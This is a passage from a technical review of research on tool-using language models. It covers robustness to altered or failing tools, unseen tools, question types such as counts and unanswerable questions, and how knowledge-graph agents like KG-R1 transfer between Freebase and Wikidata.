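After this training, the tests may no longer measure the same thing. Lv and colleagues generated the disturbances with a program that had no information about the variations in the test, used no test pattern in training, and kept the two databases separate. These precautions rule out copied examples, but they don't make the *kind* of disturbance new. Their examples of training feedback include a message that redirects the model to another tool, which the second column tests, and the solvability transcripts show a fatal error with no alternative, which the last column tests. The retrained model had therefore practised situations that were unfamiliar to the plain SFT model, much as the film-trained model has practised film questions before it sees a new one.

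The rows with a single disturbance are more informative, because each model was tested on some situations it had not been trained on. Refusal did not carry over at all, staying at about 2% without solvability transcripts. Training on odd feedback did carry over somewhat to contrary descriptions, cutting the loss they caused from 50% to 30%, even though those transcripts did not alter any descriptions.

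### Leaving out a whole kind of failure

In *AgentRobustBench* (listed by ICML under an earlier title, *When Simulation Lies*), Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) adapted a technique from robotics, where engineers vary friction or lighting in simulation so that a robot can cope with the real world. Their method, ToolRL-DR, used RL to train the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 16 kinds of disturbance that fit into a written prompt, such as typing errors, duplicate tool names and misleading tool labels. They deliberately held out failures that occur while a tool is running.

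The test then made the model's first call fail, with a timeout, a server error or one of four similar problems, and scored the next attempt. Compared with the same RL on clean data, ToolRL-DR reduced the loss of accuracy from 31.5 to 23.1 points, or by 27%. The untrained model puts that figure in a different light:

| Qwen2.5-3B | No failure | First call fails |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.8% | 37.1% |
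| SFT on clean data | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| RL on clean data | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| ToolRL-DR | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The untrained model lost 23.7 points, almost the same as ToolRL-DR. Training on clean data made the model worse at recovering, and far worse with SFT, while training on varied data mostly prevented this. The gain over the untrained model was 4 points, too little to interpret from one training run.

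Zhou and colleagues think that the varied data taught the model to keep trying. Failures fell from 808 to 702 out of 1,194. The model gave up without a second call in about 240 cases, down from 380, but wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 462, so some of its added persistence led to wrong calls.

They also held out misleading tool labels. Models often chose a tool because its name ended in something like `_Fast` or `_Budget`, even when its description listed a higher cost. RL on clean data gave 18.8% accuracy. Training on the other prompt disturbances raised this to 23.0%, and adding misleading labels to a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. Roughly a third of the improvement therefore came without training on misleading labels.

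### Tools the model has never met

When researchers test with entirely new tools instead of altered versions of familiar ones, they need to say how new the tools are. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* by comparing each test tool's documentation with that of the training tools. They used a separate model to turn every description into a vector, then sorted the test tools into low, medium and high similarity.

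Gao and colleagues' system, ToolMaster, learns to try tools before relying on them. One question asked how many more letters one person's first name has than the first name of another person's sibling. Before looking for the sibling, ToolMaster tested the name-extracting tool on the two people named in the question. A model trained by another method passed a nonexistent argument, `output_format`, and got an error. Gao and colleagues also compared ToolMaster with a version that learned from successful transcripts without trial calls. When a question needed tools from all three groups, the comparison model favoured those most like its training tools, while ToolMaster used the groups about equally. ToolMaster's advantage was also larger on questions that needed at least one low-similarity tool.

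On TMDB, a held-out set of film-database tasks, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 69. Four versions that Gao and colleagues trained by other methods scored between 56 and 68, while ToolMaster scored 86. With the newer Qwen3-8B, ToolMaster's gain over the untrained model shrank from 17 points to 3. Trying tools out also takes time, and it can be dangerous if a tool does something harmful, such as deleting records.

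*AutoTool* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger catalogue of 1,346 tools, of which 460 appeared in training and 886 did not. Its model writes a reason for its choice and then produces a vector instead of a tool's name. The closer a tool's description is to that vector, the more likely the software is to pick that tool. The model therefore cannot select a tool simply by writing a name it remembers. With only the 886 unseen tools available, it scored 43.8 on HotpotQA, a set of chained questions, against 45.1 with the full catalogue. On a mathematics competition, the drop was also under 2 points.

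The result is encouraging for users who keep adding tools, but it doesn't show how different the new tools were from the familiar ones. The new tools fall into the broad categories of code, search, and image tools, and an unseen search engine does much the same job as a familiar one. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Zou and colleagues do not break the scores down by similarity, so near-duplicates could account for much of the success.

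### Knowing a tool or knowing when to name it

Some systems give the model no description to read. Instead, they add a new token, or vocabulary item, for each tool and train the model first to link each description to its token, then to produce the right token for a user's request. *ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) tested what such models know about their tools.

After both stages, one version of the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma3 placed a correct tool among its top 50 for 95.7% of ToolBench requests. But when the researchers showed it a tool's token and asked what the tool does, it did little better than chance. It got 31.4% of four-option questions right, where guessing gives 25%, and 50% of yes-or-no questions. ToolBench requests are long and repeat much of the documentation. On short requests of the kind people type, the model's retrieval success rate fell to 43.8%.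 Retraining on short requests raised that to 87.8%, but accuracy on the four-option questions fell to 26.0%.

Most of that knowledge had been there after the first stage, when the model answered 55.4% of the four-option questions. But ToolBench's tools are public, and Gemma3 may have read about them in pretraining. To separate the two sources, Hathidara and colleagues applied a version of the first stage to a company's private catalogue of 8,283 tools for personnel and finance:

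| After the first stage | Four options (chance 25%) | Yes or no (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Private personnel tools | 50% | 67% |
| Private finance tools | 52% | 80% |
| Public ToolBench tools, same recipe | 45% | 80% |

The model could not have read about the private tools beforehand, yet it did about as well on them as on the public ones. Training can therefore put real knowledge of a tool into the weights. However, the researchers report no score for an untrained model, which might guess some answers from general knowledge of how finance software works. They also did not run the second stage on the private catalogue, so it is unknown whether the knowledge would have faded there too.

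This experiment tests whether the model remembers descriptions it has studied, not whether it can read a new one. A private catalogue would also suit a test of reading if an experimenter put the descriptions in the prompt and skipped the training, because the model could not then rely on remembered names or on pretraining on those tools.

### Which changes are fair?

It is reasonable to call a change fair if a careful person with the same documentation and results could work out what to do. Most of these changes meet that standard. Companies rename functions, add shortcuts, and change units or the required order of calls, and they usually document it. Services also time out. A skilled user should cope with all of this, so the failures on reversed order and fatal errors are the most serious in this group.

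Random names such as `Tool_c3d8` are artificial, but they are fair because the description still contains everything the model needs. They are best used to diagnose whether a model relies on familiar names, and a modest drop in performance is no reason to call it unskilled.

The contrary description is closer to an attack. Software contains outdated functions with familiar names, but a coordinate finder that always returns the Eiffel Tower is a trap. A careful reader would avoid it, and so should a model that connects to tools written by strangers. Some of Zhou and colleagues' tests go further and put a misleading description on the correct tool. A person who trusted the documentation might fail those too, so a low score on them is weak evidence about whether the model reads descriptions.

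Zhou and colleagues link each of their 22 disturbances to a bug report or an earlier study. In one report, the agent software froze when two servers offered tools with the same name. Such reports show that a problem occurs, but not how often, and the researchers made the first call fail in every runtime test. Their average over all disturbances therefore doesn't predict performance in ordinary use. Scores for documented changes, breakdowns and deliberate traps are more useful when researchers report them separately, each next to the untrained model's score.

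## What do questions that lookup cannot answer add to the test?

The tests in the previous section changed the tool but mostly kept the same kinds of question. An experimenter can also keep the tool and the subject but ask a question that no stored record answers. A model that has only learned to fetch facts will struggle with such questions, even about familiar films.

### Eight kinds of non-lookup question

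| Type | Film question | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Count | How many of Ridley Scott's films came out before 1990? | Find every matching film and count each once |
| Superlative | Which of his films came out first? | Check the year of every film |
| Comparison | Is *Alien* older than *Blade Runner*? | Fetch two values and compare them |
| Ranking | What is the order of his films by IMDb rating? | Fetch every rating and sort them |
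| Set operation | Which actors appear in both films? | Fetch two lists and keep the overlap |
| Negation | Which of his films are not in English? | Fetch all the films and remove some |
| Time summary | In which decade did he release the most films? | Group all the films by date |
| Unanswerable | What did *Kismet* cost to make? | Recognise that the graph has no budgets |

Benchmarks divide these questions differently. *MCTS-KBQA* (2025) lists conjunctions, compositions, comparatives and superlatives as the four types in CWQ, a set of complex questions over Freebase. It lists nine types, including counts and yes/no checks, for KQA Pro, a set over Wikidata. A high score on "complex questions" may therefore come mostly from chained lookups.

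Apart from the unanswerable questions, all these types share a structure. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, describe it for questions about an agent's log of its own past actions:

*y* = *g*(*S*), where *S* is the set of records that meet the question's conditions.

The operation *g* counts, groups, orders or lists the members of *S*. In a plain lookup, *S* has one member and *g* returns it. The researchers call the size of *S* the aggregation load, which can be large even when the question is short.

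### One count, call by call

Suppose a small copy of the film graph holds six films by Ridley Scott. With KG-R1's four commands, a model could answer the first question in the table like this:

| Round | Call or answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_head_entities(directed_by, Ridley Scott)` | Alien, Black Rain, Blade Runner, The Counselor, The Duellists, Thelma & Louise |
| 2 | `get_tail_entities(Alien, release_year)` | 1979 |
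| 3 | `get_tail_entities(Black Rain, release_year)` | 1989 |
| 4 | `get_tail_entities(Blade Runner, release_year)` | 1982 |
| 5 | `get_tail_entities(The Counselor, release_year)` | 2013 |
| 6 | `get_tail_entities(The Duellists, release_year)` | 1977 |
| 7 | `get_tail_entities(Thelma & Louise, release_year)` | 1991 |
| 8 | Answer: 4 | |

Lookup training covered each call, but not the plan for combining them. The number of calls depends on how many films the first call returns, so a memorised sequence cannot work for every director. Lookup training also never rewarded the model for continuing after it found a matching film.

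If the model skips *Black Rain*, it answers 3 and gets no marks. If the question had asked *which* films came out before 1990, the same omission would have given an F1 of 86. If a model handles each record correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent and never cancel out, it will count six records correctly 89% of the time and fifty records 36% of the time.

Errors can also cancel out. A model that misses *Black Rain* but wrongly includes *Thelma & Louise* still answers 4. So does a model that never checks *The Counselor*, which doesn't belong in the count. Researchers therefore can't tell from the answer alone whether the model gathered the evidence, so they need to check its calls as well.

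The data must also make each condition affect the answer. If all of Scott's films predated 1990, a model could ignore the date and still be right. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, guard against this in the company databases they generate. They plant records that meet all but one of a question's conditions, and they run programs written to drop a condition or ignore a link between tables. If one of these programs gets the exact answer, they flag the question for repair.

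### Which types are hard for every model?

A low score on counts does not show that lookup training failed to transfer, because counts may be hard for any model. Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026), in *FinSheet-Bench*, tested ten model configurations on made-up investment spreadsheets. They put the whole spreadsheet in the prompt and gave the models no tools, so the models did not have to search for records. These are the percentages of correct answers:

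| Type, as the researchers label it | All ten | Best three |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | 89.1 | 93.6 |
| List extraction | 85.5 | 93.3 |
| Filtering | 70.9 | 84.1 |
| Aggregation, such as averages | 53.7 | 76.2 |
| Counting | 41.7 | 66.7 |
| Sorting | 37.5 | 79.2 |
| Complex aggregation (a median of ratios) | 19.6 | 33.3 |

The first column includes two models from 2024, so the second is a better guide to what models could do in early 2026. Even the three models in the second column did far worse on counts and medians than on lookups, with all the data in view.

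The "simple lookup" category includes a count ("How many funds are there?") and a superlative ("Which fund is the latest?"). The "counting" questions ask for a separate number for every fund, so each answer contains three to nine counts. Converting the spreadsheets to plain text removed the colours and borders that separate one fund from the next, so a model may have counted correctly but put a company in the wrong fund.

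With tools, the gap can be wider. Gruenbaum and colleagues gave nine models access to a fictional financial company's sales, support and call records. Each model answered 33 questions three times, and overall accuracy ranged from 42.4% to 76.8%. The averages by type were:

| Type | Correct |
|---|---|
| Filtering | 92.6% |
| Questions across several systems | 39.6% |
| Rankings | 11.1% |
| Time questions | 7.4% |
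| Superlatives | 6.2% |
| Chained questions | 3.7% |

The extreme success rates may rest on very few questions. Nine models with three attempts each make 27 runs per question, so 3.7% (one success in 27) and 92.6% (25 in 27) could each come from a single question. The 6.2% for superlatives fits five successes in 81 runs, or three questions.

The 3.7% also measures more than plain chained lookups. One of the hardest questions asked for the total call time of the customer with the most valuable open deals. A model has to add up the value of each customer's open deals, find the customer with the largest total, and then add up that customer's call time.

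Only 119 of the 330 failed runs gave a wrong answer. In the others, the model refused a question that had an answer (99 runs), did not answer before the run ended (106), or gave a malformed answer (6). All 23 failures by Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate model, were refusals or runs without an answer.

The test's limits probably contributed. It allowed a model at most 25 turns and 40 tool calls, and cut off each result at 8,000 characters. No model found the median time to resolve a support ticket, which depends on all the resolved tickets. The film example has the same problem under *GraphDancer*'s limit of ten rounds. One call lists the films and each film needs another, so even a model with a perfect plan would run out of calls for any director with more than nine films.

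### When the tool does the counting

A command that counts an entity's neighbours makes some counts easy (see the first section). Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) give their agents such a command, `count_edges`, in *Wikidata Search Traces*. It cannot filter by date, so to answer "How many of Ridley Scott's films came out before 1990?" an agent must still check each film.

Code execution goes further. A short script can fetch all the films, check their years and print the total, so neither the length of the list nor the model's arithmetic matters much. In a follow-up, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, wrote 27 questions about a larger company with 250 customers and 3,000 support tickets. One asks what percentage of customers in each size class have an urgent ticket still open. Each model had one attempt per question:

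| Model | Correct with code | Correct without code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 1 |

The version without code allowed 165 tool calls, so the tight limits of the earlier test do not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol got only one answer right. Having a model read thousands of records and combine them in its own text is a different task from having it write a script to do so. A researcher who trains a model without code and then tests it with code might credit the tool training with a programming ability that the base model already had.

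With code, the main difficulty becomes stating exactly what to count. Yang and colleagues built a system in which a model writes a query and a program runs it. Of the 148 wrong answers they examined, they excluded those with a faulty reference answer, faulty grading or an unclear cause. In 51 of the remaining 104, the query did not express the question. In one case, a search for "drawer 1" also matched "drawer 10". When the researchers wrote the queries themselves, the system answered 99.2% of the questions for which the log recorded the necessary events. In the film example, the model has to make similar decisions, such as whether to count a film that Scott co-directed.

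Code also does not help a model find evidence it is not already looking for. Gruenbaum and colleagues added eight questions about facts that no question or document states. These questions look like lookups because a record seems to contain the answer. One question is what discount a customer is owed. The contract record shows 0%, but a salesperson promised a discount on a recorded call, and the discount's size depends on the customer's urgent tickets. The best agent answered correctly in 18 of 24 attempts, and code did not help the two strongest models.

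The work by Chenene and colleagues suggests that code can help with chained lookups too. They gave two models the same graph functions either as direct tool calls or inside a Python program that kept the results:

| 50 chained questions | Direct calls | Through Python |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 9 correct | 19 correct |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 correct | 28 correct |

With Python, gpt-6-luna made an average of 15,575 graph calls per question instead of 13, so the gain combines better handling of results with far more searching. The gain is also weak evidence about count questions, because the researchers aimed for only a tenth of their chained questions to require lists, counts or extremes.

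Researchers should report scores with and without code separately. Scores without code show whether a model can carry out a long procedure to the end, while scores with code show whether it can specify the procedure. A user whose system always has a code interpreter may care only about the scores with code.

### Guesses and trigger words

Many counts are small, so a model can guess them. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, built AGGBench, which asks questions such as how many datasets a collection of research papers uses for a certain purpose. More than half of its 362 questions have five answers or fewer. The researchers measure the error in the count separately from recall, the share of relevant passages that the system found. Their main comparison uses GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, but it illustrates a problem that doesn't depend on the model:

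| Method | Recall | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0% | 3.7 |
| Ordinary passage search | 0.8% | 2.3 |
| DFA, the researchers' method | 21.1% | 3.2 |

Ordinary search found almost none of the evidence, yet its counts were more accurate than DFA's. When the researchers ran DFA with newer models, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-32B both found almost half of the evidence, but their counts were off by an average of 2.9 and 5.1, respectively. A small error in the count is therefore only a weak sign that a system found the right records.

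The researchers also divide each error by the true count. By that measure, a program that always answers 0 scores no worse than about 1, and five of the eleven methods they compared averaged worse. Yes/no questions are even easier to guess, since a coin toss gets half of them right. A fair test would include a wide range of counts and report how well a constant guess scores.

Language models can also be too lenient as graders, so a program is safer for checking numerical answers. Yang and colleagues compared a language model's grades with those of a simple program and read every answer on which the two disagreed. In 36 of 47 cases, the language model had accepted a wrong answer, often a count that was one or two too low.

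A system's accuracy may also depend on the wording of a question. In the same study, one memory system correctly answered every question about how many times an agent had moved around a simulated home, across 30 complete logs. When the researchers instead asked how *often* the agent had moved, accuracy fell to 46.7%. On 36 logs of software work, a similar change lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 8.3%. The logs and the correct answers were the same in both versions.

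The system's developers had built in this shortcut by adding a counter that switched on when a question contained phrases such as "how many times". Without the counter, the language model had to count for itself, and in the simulated homes it did about as well as when it simply read the logs (43.3%). The researchers' query-writing system scored the same with both wordings.

A trained model could learn a similar habit if every counting question in its training began with "How many". Testing each question in at least two wordings would reveal the habit. For the film example, the second wording could be "Give the number of pre-1990 films that Ridley Scott directed."

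### Questions without an answer

The right response to an unanswerable question is to say what is missing, but lookup training may never include examples of this. Chenene and colleagues acknowledge that none of their 10,235 training transcripts shows a model reporting that there is no answer. During testing, they also told the models that every question has an answer. As the previous section showed for broken tools, a model that has only practised answerable questions may invent an answer.

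*What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four causes of unanswerable questions: false premises, missing information, non-existent entities and unresolved ambiguity. A question whose answer is zero fits none of these categories. In the small graph above, "How many films did Ridley Scott direct before 1970?" has the answer 0, whereas the question about the cost of *Kismet* has no answer. Negation carries a related risk, because a missing link can mean either that a fact is false or that nobody recorded it.

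A test needs answerable questions too, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get full marks. Tan and colleagues combine the two:

joint score = 0.7 × accuracy on answerable questions + 0.3 × share of acceptable responses to unanswerable ones.

A model that always refuses scores 30. The weights can decide which method looks better, as when the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2 written advice on handling such questions:

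| | Acceptable responses | Accuracy | Joint score | Joint score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ, no advice | 19.5 | 51.0 | 41.6 | 35.3 |
| KUQ, advice | 60.7 | 44.7 | 49.5 | 52.7 |
| UAQFact, no advice | 65.3 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| UAQFact, advice | 87.0 | 51.2 | 61.9 | 69.1 |

On KUQ, a set of questions written by people, the advice helped under either weighting. On UAQFact, which comes from a knowledge graph, the advice lowered the score under the researchers' weighting but would have raised it under equal weights. Reporting both parts of the score separately keeps the result from depending on the weighting.

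The same study tested transfer between the two sets, using notes the agent had made from earlier questions. With notes from KUQ, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave more acceptable responses on UAQFact, but its accuracy fell, and the joint score dropped for all four methods of making notes. The notes seem to have transferred general caution more than an ability to recognise unanswerable questions. The model's weights never changed, so the result may not hold for training.

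### Holding a question type out of training

To measure transfer between question types, researchers have to train a model on some types and test it on others. The FinSheet-Bench, Era and AGGBench results compare existing models, so they show which questions are hard but not what any particular training contributed. A high score at GrailQA's zero-shot level doesn't establish transfer between question types either, because a question needs only one new relation to count as zero-shot.

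Experiments that train a tool-using language model only on lookups and then test it on counts or superlatives appear to be rare. Several studies come close. *KBQA-R1* reports scores by logical operation and finds that competing methods do poorly on rare ones, but those operations did appear in training. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* reports KG-R1's scores on new graphs as averages over all questions, which could hide a failure on one question type.

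*AgentHop* (2026) tests existing models on questions about scientific papers. It varies both the number of papers a question needs and the depth of the search, and it records what a model does after reaching the first correct paper. GPT-5.3 Codex's accuracy varied by no more than 17 points across the four combinations, while DeepSeek-chat's collapsed on the deeper questions that needed more than one paper. Running such a test before and after lookup training could show whether the training teaches a model to stop searching too early.

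Research on graph-embedding models, which represent entities as points or regions in space and do not call tools, offers a clearer precedent. *Fully Geometric Multi-Hop Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Transitive Relations* (2025) uses fourteen kinds of query. The training data include simple paths, intersections and some negations, but omit four other kinds, two of which involve unions ("films by Scott *or* Dieterle"). The test covers all fourteen. A tool-use study could divide its questions in the same way.

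The closest match among systems that use language models is GTSQA, a set of 32,099 questions over Wikidata. In *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) kept some relation types and, separately, some question shapes out of training. New relation types occur in 37.2% of the test questions and new shapes in 47.3%. They trained several retrievers, which pick facts from the graph, and had GPT-5-mini answer from those facts.

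A single score for "unseen" questions would have hidden that different retrievers failed on different kinds of novelty. Those that predict a path of relation names did poorly on new relations. SubgraphRAG, which scores all the links near the entities in the question, did well on new relations but worse than RoG, one of the path-based retrievers, on most new shapes. It did especially poorly when two paths met and the question then required another step, as in "Who wrote the film that Ridley Scott directed and Harrison Ford starred in?"

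GTSQA deliberately leaves out counts and negation, so its new question shapes are still lookups or combinations of lookups. The researchers also measure how much each retriever improves on GPT-5-mini without retrieval. This comparison does not fully show whether a retriever struggles with a shape because it is new or because it is hard, since some shapes may be hard even for a retriever trained on them.

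### A crossed design

A study could separate these effects by varying the domain and the question type independently. The film-trained model would learn from lookups only and then take four tests:

| | Lookups (in training) | Counts (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| **Films (in training)** | Did the training work? | Can the model combine familiar calls in a new way? |
| **Medicine (held out)** | Does the skill survive new entities and relations? | Does it survive both changes at once? |

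The medical counting questions should need the same structure of calls as the film counting questions. "How many drugs for type 2 diabetes cause nausea?" would work, because the model first lists the drugs that treat the disease and then checks the side effects of each. Both sets should also require a similar amount of aggregation.

Each cell should report the gain over the base model with the same tool. Every current base model has met counting questions in pretraining, so "held out" here only means absent from the tool training. If the two kinds of novelty act independently, the gain in the last cell should be

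gain on film counts + gain on medical lookups − gain on film lookups.

Suppose training adds 40 points on film lookups, 15 on film counts and 30 on medical lookups. The formula predicts a gain of 5 points on medical counts. A much lower gain would mean that new vocabulary and new operations are harder together than separately. The prediction is rough because a score near 0 or 100 has little room to move.

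Training a second model on the same number of film questions, but with both lookups and counts, would show whether counts, the held-out type, can be learned. If that model gained 45 points on film counts and the lookup-trained model gained 15, lookup practice would have produced a third of the gain from practice that included counts. If both gained 15, leaving counts out of training would have made no difference, and the limit would come from the task, the cap on calls or the model.

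List questions would help show why a model gets a count wrong. "Which of Ridley Scott's films came out before 1990?" requires the same calls as the count question, but the model doesn't have to total the films. A model that lists the right films but gives the wrong count has a problem with counting, while one that lists only *Alien* stopped searching too soon. If lookup training causes models to stop early, the gain on film counts could be negative.

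## Can a model trained to query one knowledge base use another?

The film-trained model is hypothetical, but its four commands come from KG-R1, a real system that was trained on questions over Freebase and then connected to Wikidata without changing its weights. FoG, a system from 2026, went the other way, from Wikidata to Freebase. Both did fairly well on the new graph. It is less clear how much their training contributed, because the commands looked the same on both graphs and an untrained model can use such commands too.

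### Why four commands can follow any path

Suppose a path leads from entity *e*₀ along relation *r*₁ to *e*₁, then along *r*₂ to *e*₂, and so on up to *e*ₙ. By definition, `get_tail_entities` with *e*₀ and *r*₁ returns every entity that *r*₁ links to *e*₀, including *e*₁. Calling it again with *e*₁ and *r*₂ returns a list that contains *e*₂, and the *n*th call returns one that contains *e*ₙ. `get_head_entities` follows links in the opposite direction. The argument doesn't depend on what the entities and relations are, so it holds for any graph of directed triples.

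It does assume that the model has already learned which relations to follow. On an unfamiliar graph, the model must list an entity's relations before choosing one, so a path of *n* links can take 2*n* calls. In the main experiments KG-R1 had at most five turns, enough for two unfamiliar links but not for three. A model that learned the schema in training can skip the listing, so the five-turn limit is more restrictive on a new graph.

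In its current version, *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* also concedes that KG-R1's design guarantees only that the calls still work after one knowledge graph is swapped for another, and that the model's success depends on how similar the two graphs are.

### What the training rewarded

KG-R1 started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and learned by RL alone. It made 16 attempts at each training question and earned rewards at two levels. A single turn earned 0.5 for a well-formed message and 0.5 for a valid call that returned something, and the last turn could earn 0.5 for a properly formatted answer. The whole attempt earned up to 1 for the answer itself, plus 1 if a correct answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved material. Each turn then received the return

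*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + λ*R*,

where *r*ₜ is the turn's own reward, *R* is the reward for the whole attempt and λ is a weight. Training compared *G*ₜ with the mean over all turns of all 16 attempts. A faulty call in a successful attempt therefore earned less credit than the useful calls around it.

None of these rewards is specific to a particular relation or subject, so a developer could use them on any graph. The paper is inconsistent about the answer reward, which is F1 in the list of weights but Hits@1 in the training algorithm. KG-R1's version of Hits@1 gives full marks if the output of a single run includes a correct answer, even if the model also adds wrong names, which would lower its F1 score.

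### One question on a new graph

A separate server holds the graph and runs the calls. To move KG-R1, the developers load another graph into the server and leave the prompt, the settings and the model alone. The prompt supplies the name of a starting entity. Here is how KG-R1, trained on Freebase, used Wikidata to answer "After whom is the Riemannian geometry named?":

| Round | Call or answer | Result |
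|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_tail_relations(Riemannian geometry)` | `named after`, `instance of`, `subclass of` and three others |
| 2 | `get_tail_entities(Riemannian geometry, named after)` | Bernhard Riemann |
| 3 | `get_head_relations(Bernhard Riemann)` | `named after` |
| 4 | `get_head_entities(named after, Bernhard Riemann)` | Riemannian geometry |
| 5 | Answer: Bernhard Riemann | |

The first two calls were enough. The model's output described the other two as confirmation, but they follow the same link backwards and would match it even if it were false. KG-R1 also followed a link in both directions on a Freebase question about Victoria Beckham's children, so this habit seems to have carried over to the new knowledge base.

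The relation was also easy to choose, because the question nearly contained its name. In another Wikidata run, the server showed relations only as codes, and the question was what "Solberg" is an instance of. KG-R1 guessed that P282 meant `type.object.name`, which is a Freebase relation. P282 is Wikidata's code for a writing system, so the call returned "Latin script". The model then tried P31, Wikidata's code for "instance of", and found the correct answer, "family name". Its final answer included both results. The run combines a general procedure (list the relations and try the likely ones) with a relation name carried over from the Freebase schema.

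### KG-R1's scores after the move

The current version of the paper reports an average Hits@1 of 77.50 after training on WebQSP and 72.82 after training on ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ). An earlier version, which also included MultiTQ, a set of questions about dated events, gives the following scores for each question set. ReKnoS prompts GPT-4o-mini to explore the graph without training.

| Question set | Graph | Qwen2.5-3B, no graph | ReKnoS | KG-R1, trained on WebQSP | KG-R1, trained on CWQ |
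|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Freebase | 13.7 | 52.9 | 59.1 | 64.7 |
| GrailQA | Freebase | 15.9 | 71.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 |
| T-REx | Wikidata | 24.4 | 78.9 | 84.5 | 85.6 |
| QALD-10 | Wikidata | 23.8 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| MultiTQ | ICEWS | 5.4 | 31.1 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
| Average over questions | | 19.8 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 72.1 |
| Average over sets | | 16.6 | 57.7 | 53.4 | 59.4 |

The average over questions mostly reflects T-REx, which supplies 5,000 of the 7,333 questions behind the current averages. SimpleQA supplies another 1,000, and both sets consist of plain lookups. If each set counts equally, the WebQSP-trained model falls behind ReKnoS. The CWQ-trained model stays slightly ahead on Hits@1, but its F1 averaged over questions is a point lower than ReKnoS's (67.2 against 68.2). Matching a prompted system with a 3-billion-parameter model is still a good result for anyone paying for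 the computing.

The two versions differ on which training set transfers better. In the earlier one, the CWQ-trained model scored higher on every test set, which the developers attributed to CWQ's longer and more varied questions. Over the four test sets that both versions share, the earlier scores average 73.4 after training on WebQSP and 76.7 after CWQ. In the current version, the average is higher after WebQSP. A difference of four or five points between training sets did not hold up when the same study was revised, so it shouldn't be given much weight.

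### What was unseen, and what came supplied

Only T-REx, QALD-10 and MultiTQ involve another knowledge base. SimpleQA and GrailQA use Freebase, as the training questions did, so they test whether the model can answer new questions, and some of their relations had probably appeared in training. GrailQA's labels don't identify these relations, because they describe what is new relative to GrailQA's own training questions.

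The model's best score is on Wikidata and one of its worst is on Freebase, even though one would expect it to do worse on the new graphs. Even among plain lookups, it scored 20 points higher on T-REx than on SimpleQA. The question sets differ so much in difficulty that we can't tell from the raw scores how much changing the graph lowered performance.

The developers also removed much of the work of using a new knowledge base. They supplied the starting entity, so the model never had to work out which of several Solbergs a question meant. For each question, they extracted a small part of the graph by starting from the given entities *and the correct answers* and following at most two links. This guarantees that the answer is present and removes most of the wrong paths. In the Riemann example, the fourth call returned only Riemannian geometry, although many other things in mathematics are named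 after him. A company that connects a model to its own graph cannot prepare it this way, because nobody knows the answers in advance.

The preparation sometimes hurt the model's performance instead. For a GrailQA question about which video games Softdisk published, the supplied starting entity was "Near West Side". KG-R1 still found seven of the twelve games, but it also returned five wrong names. Such faults may explain part of its low GrailQA score.

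Hits@1 does not penalize wrong names listed alongside a correct one. When asked which film Mike Jefferies wrote and Nick Cannon starred in, KG-R1 listed four films, one of them right, which earned full marks under Hits@1 but an F1 of 40. Hits@1 and F1 are close on T-REx (85.6 and 81.3 for the CWQ-trained model) but further apart on GrailQA (50.2 and 42.8) and MultiTQ (38.9 and 27.1), so answers that are incomplete or include wrong names are more common on the harder sets.

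### What an untrained model does with the same tool

The biggest gap in KG-R1's transfer results is that they don't include the untrained 3B model using the four commands. KG-R1 compares the trained 3B model with the same model without a graph, and with other systems that use one. The rise from 19.8 to 72.1 therefore mixes the benefit of having the graph with the benefit of training.

*Search-on-Graph-R1* shows how large the first part can be. Its single command, `Search`, returns an entity's neighbours in a chosen direction, and Sun, Hao and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with it before and after training:

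| Llama-3.1-8B | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no graph (best of three prompts) | 62.2 | 42.0 | 28.8 |
| Untrained, with `Search` | 50.9 | 35.3 | 55.5 |
| After SFT and RL, with `Search` | 91.7 | 88.7 | 90.0 |

Giving the untrained model the tool nearly doubled its score on GrailQA but lowered it on the other two sets. Without the middle row, which shows the untrained model with the tool, a reader would credit training with 61 points on GrailQA when it contributed about 35. For KG-R1, the equivalent row could be anywhere between the two extremes, and producing it would take little compute because it needs no training.

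*Search-on-Graph-R1* provides no evidence of transfer between knowledge bases. The researchers trained a separate model for each of three question sets, all of which use Freebase, and they list Wikidata as untested. When they write that their approach "transfers across model families", they mean that the same recipe also worked on a Qwen model.

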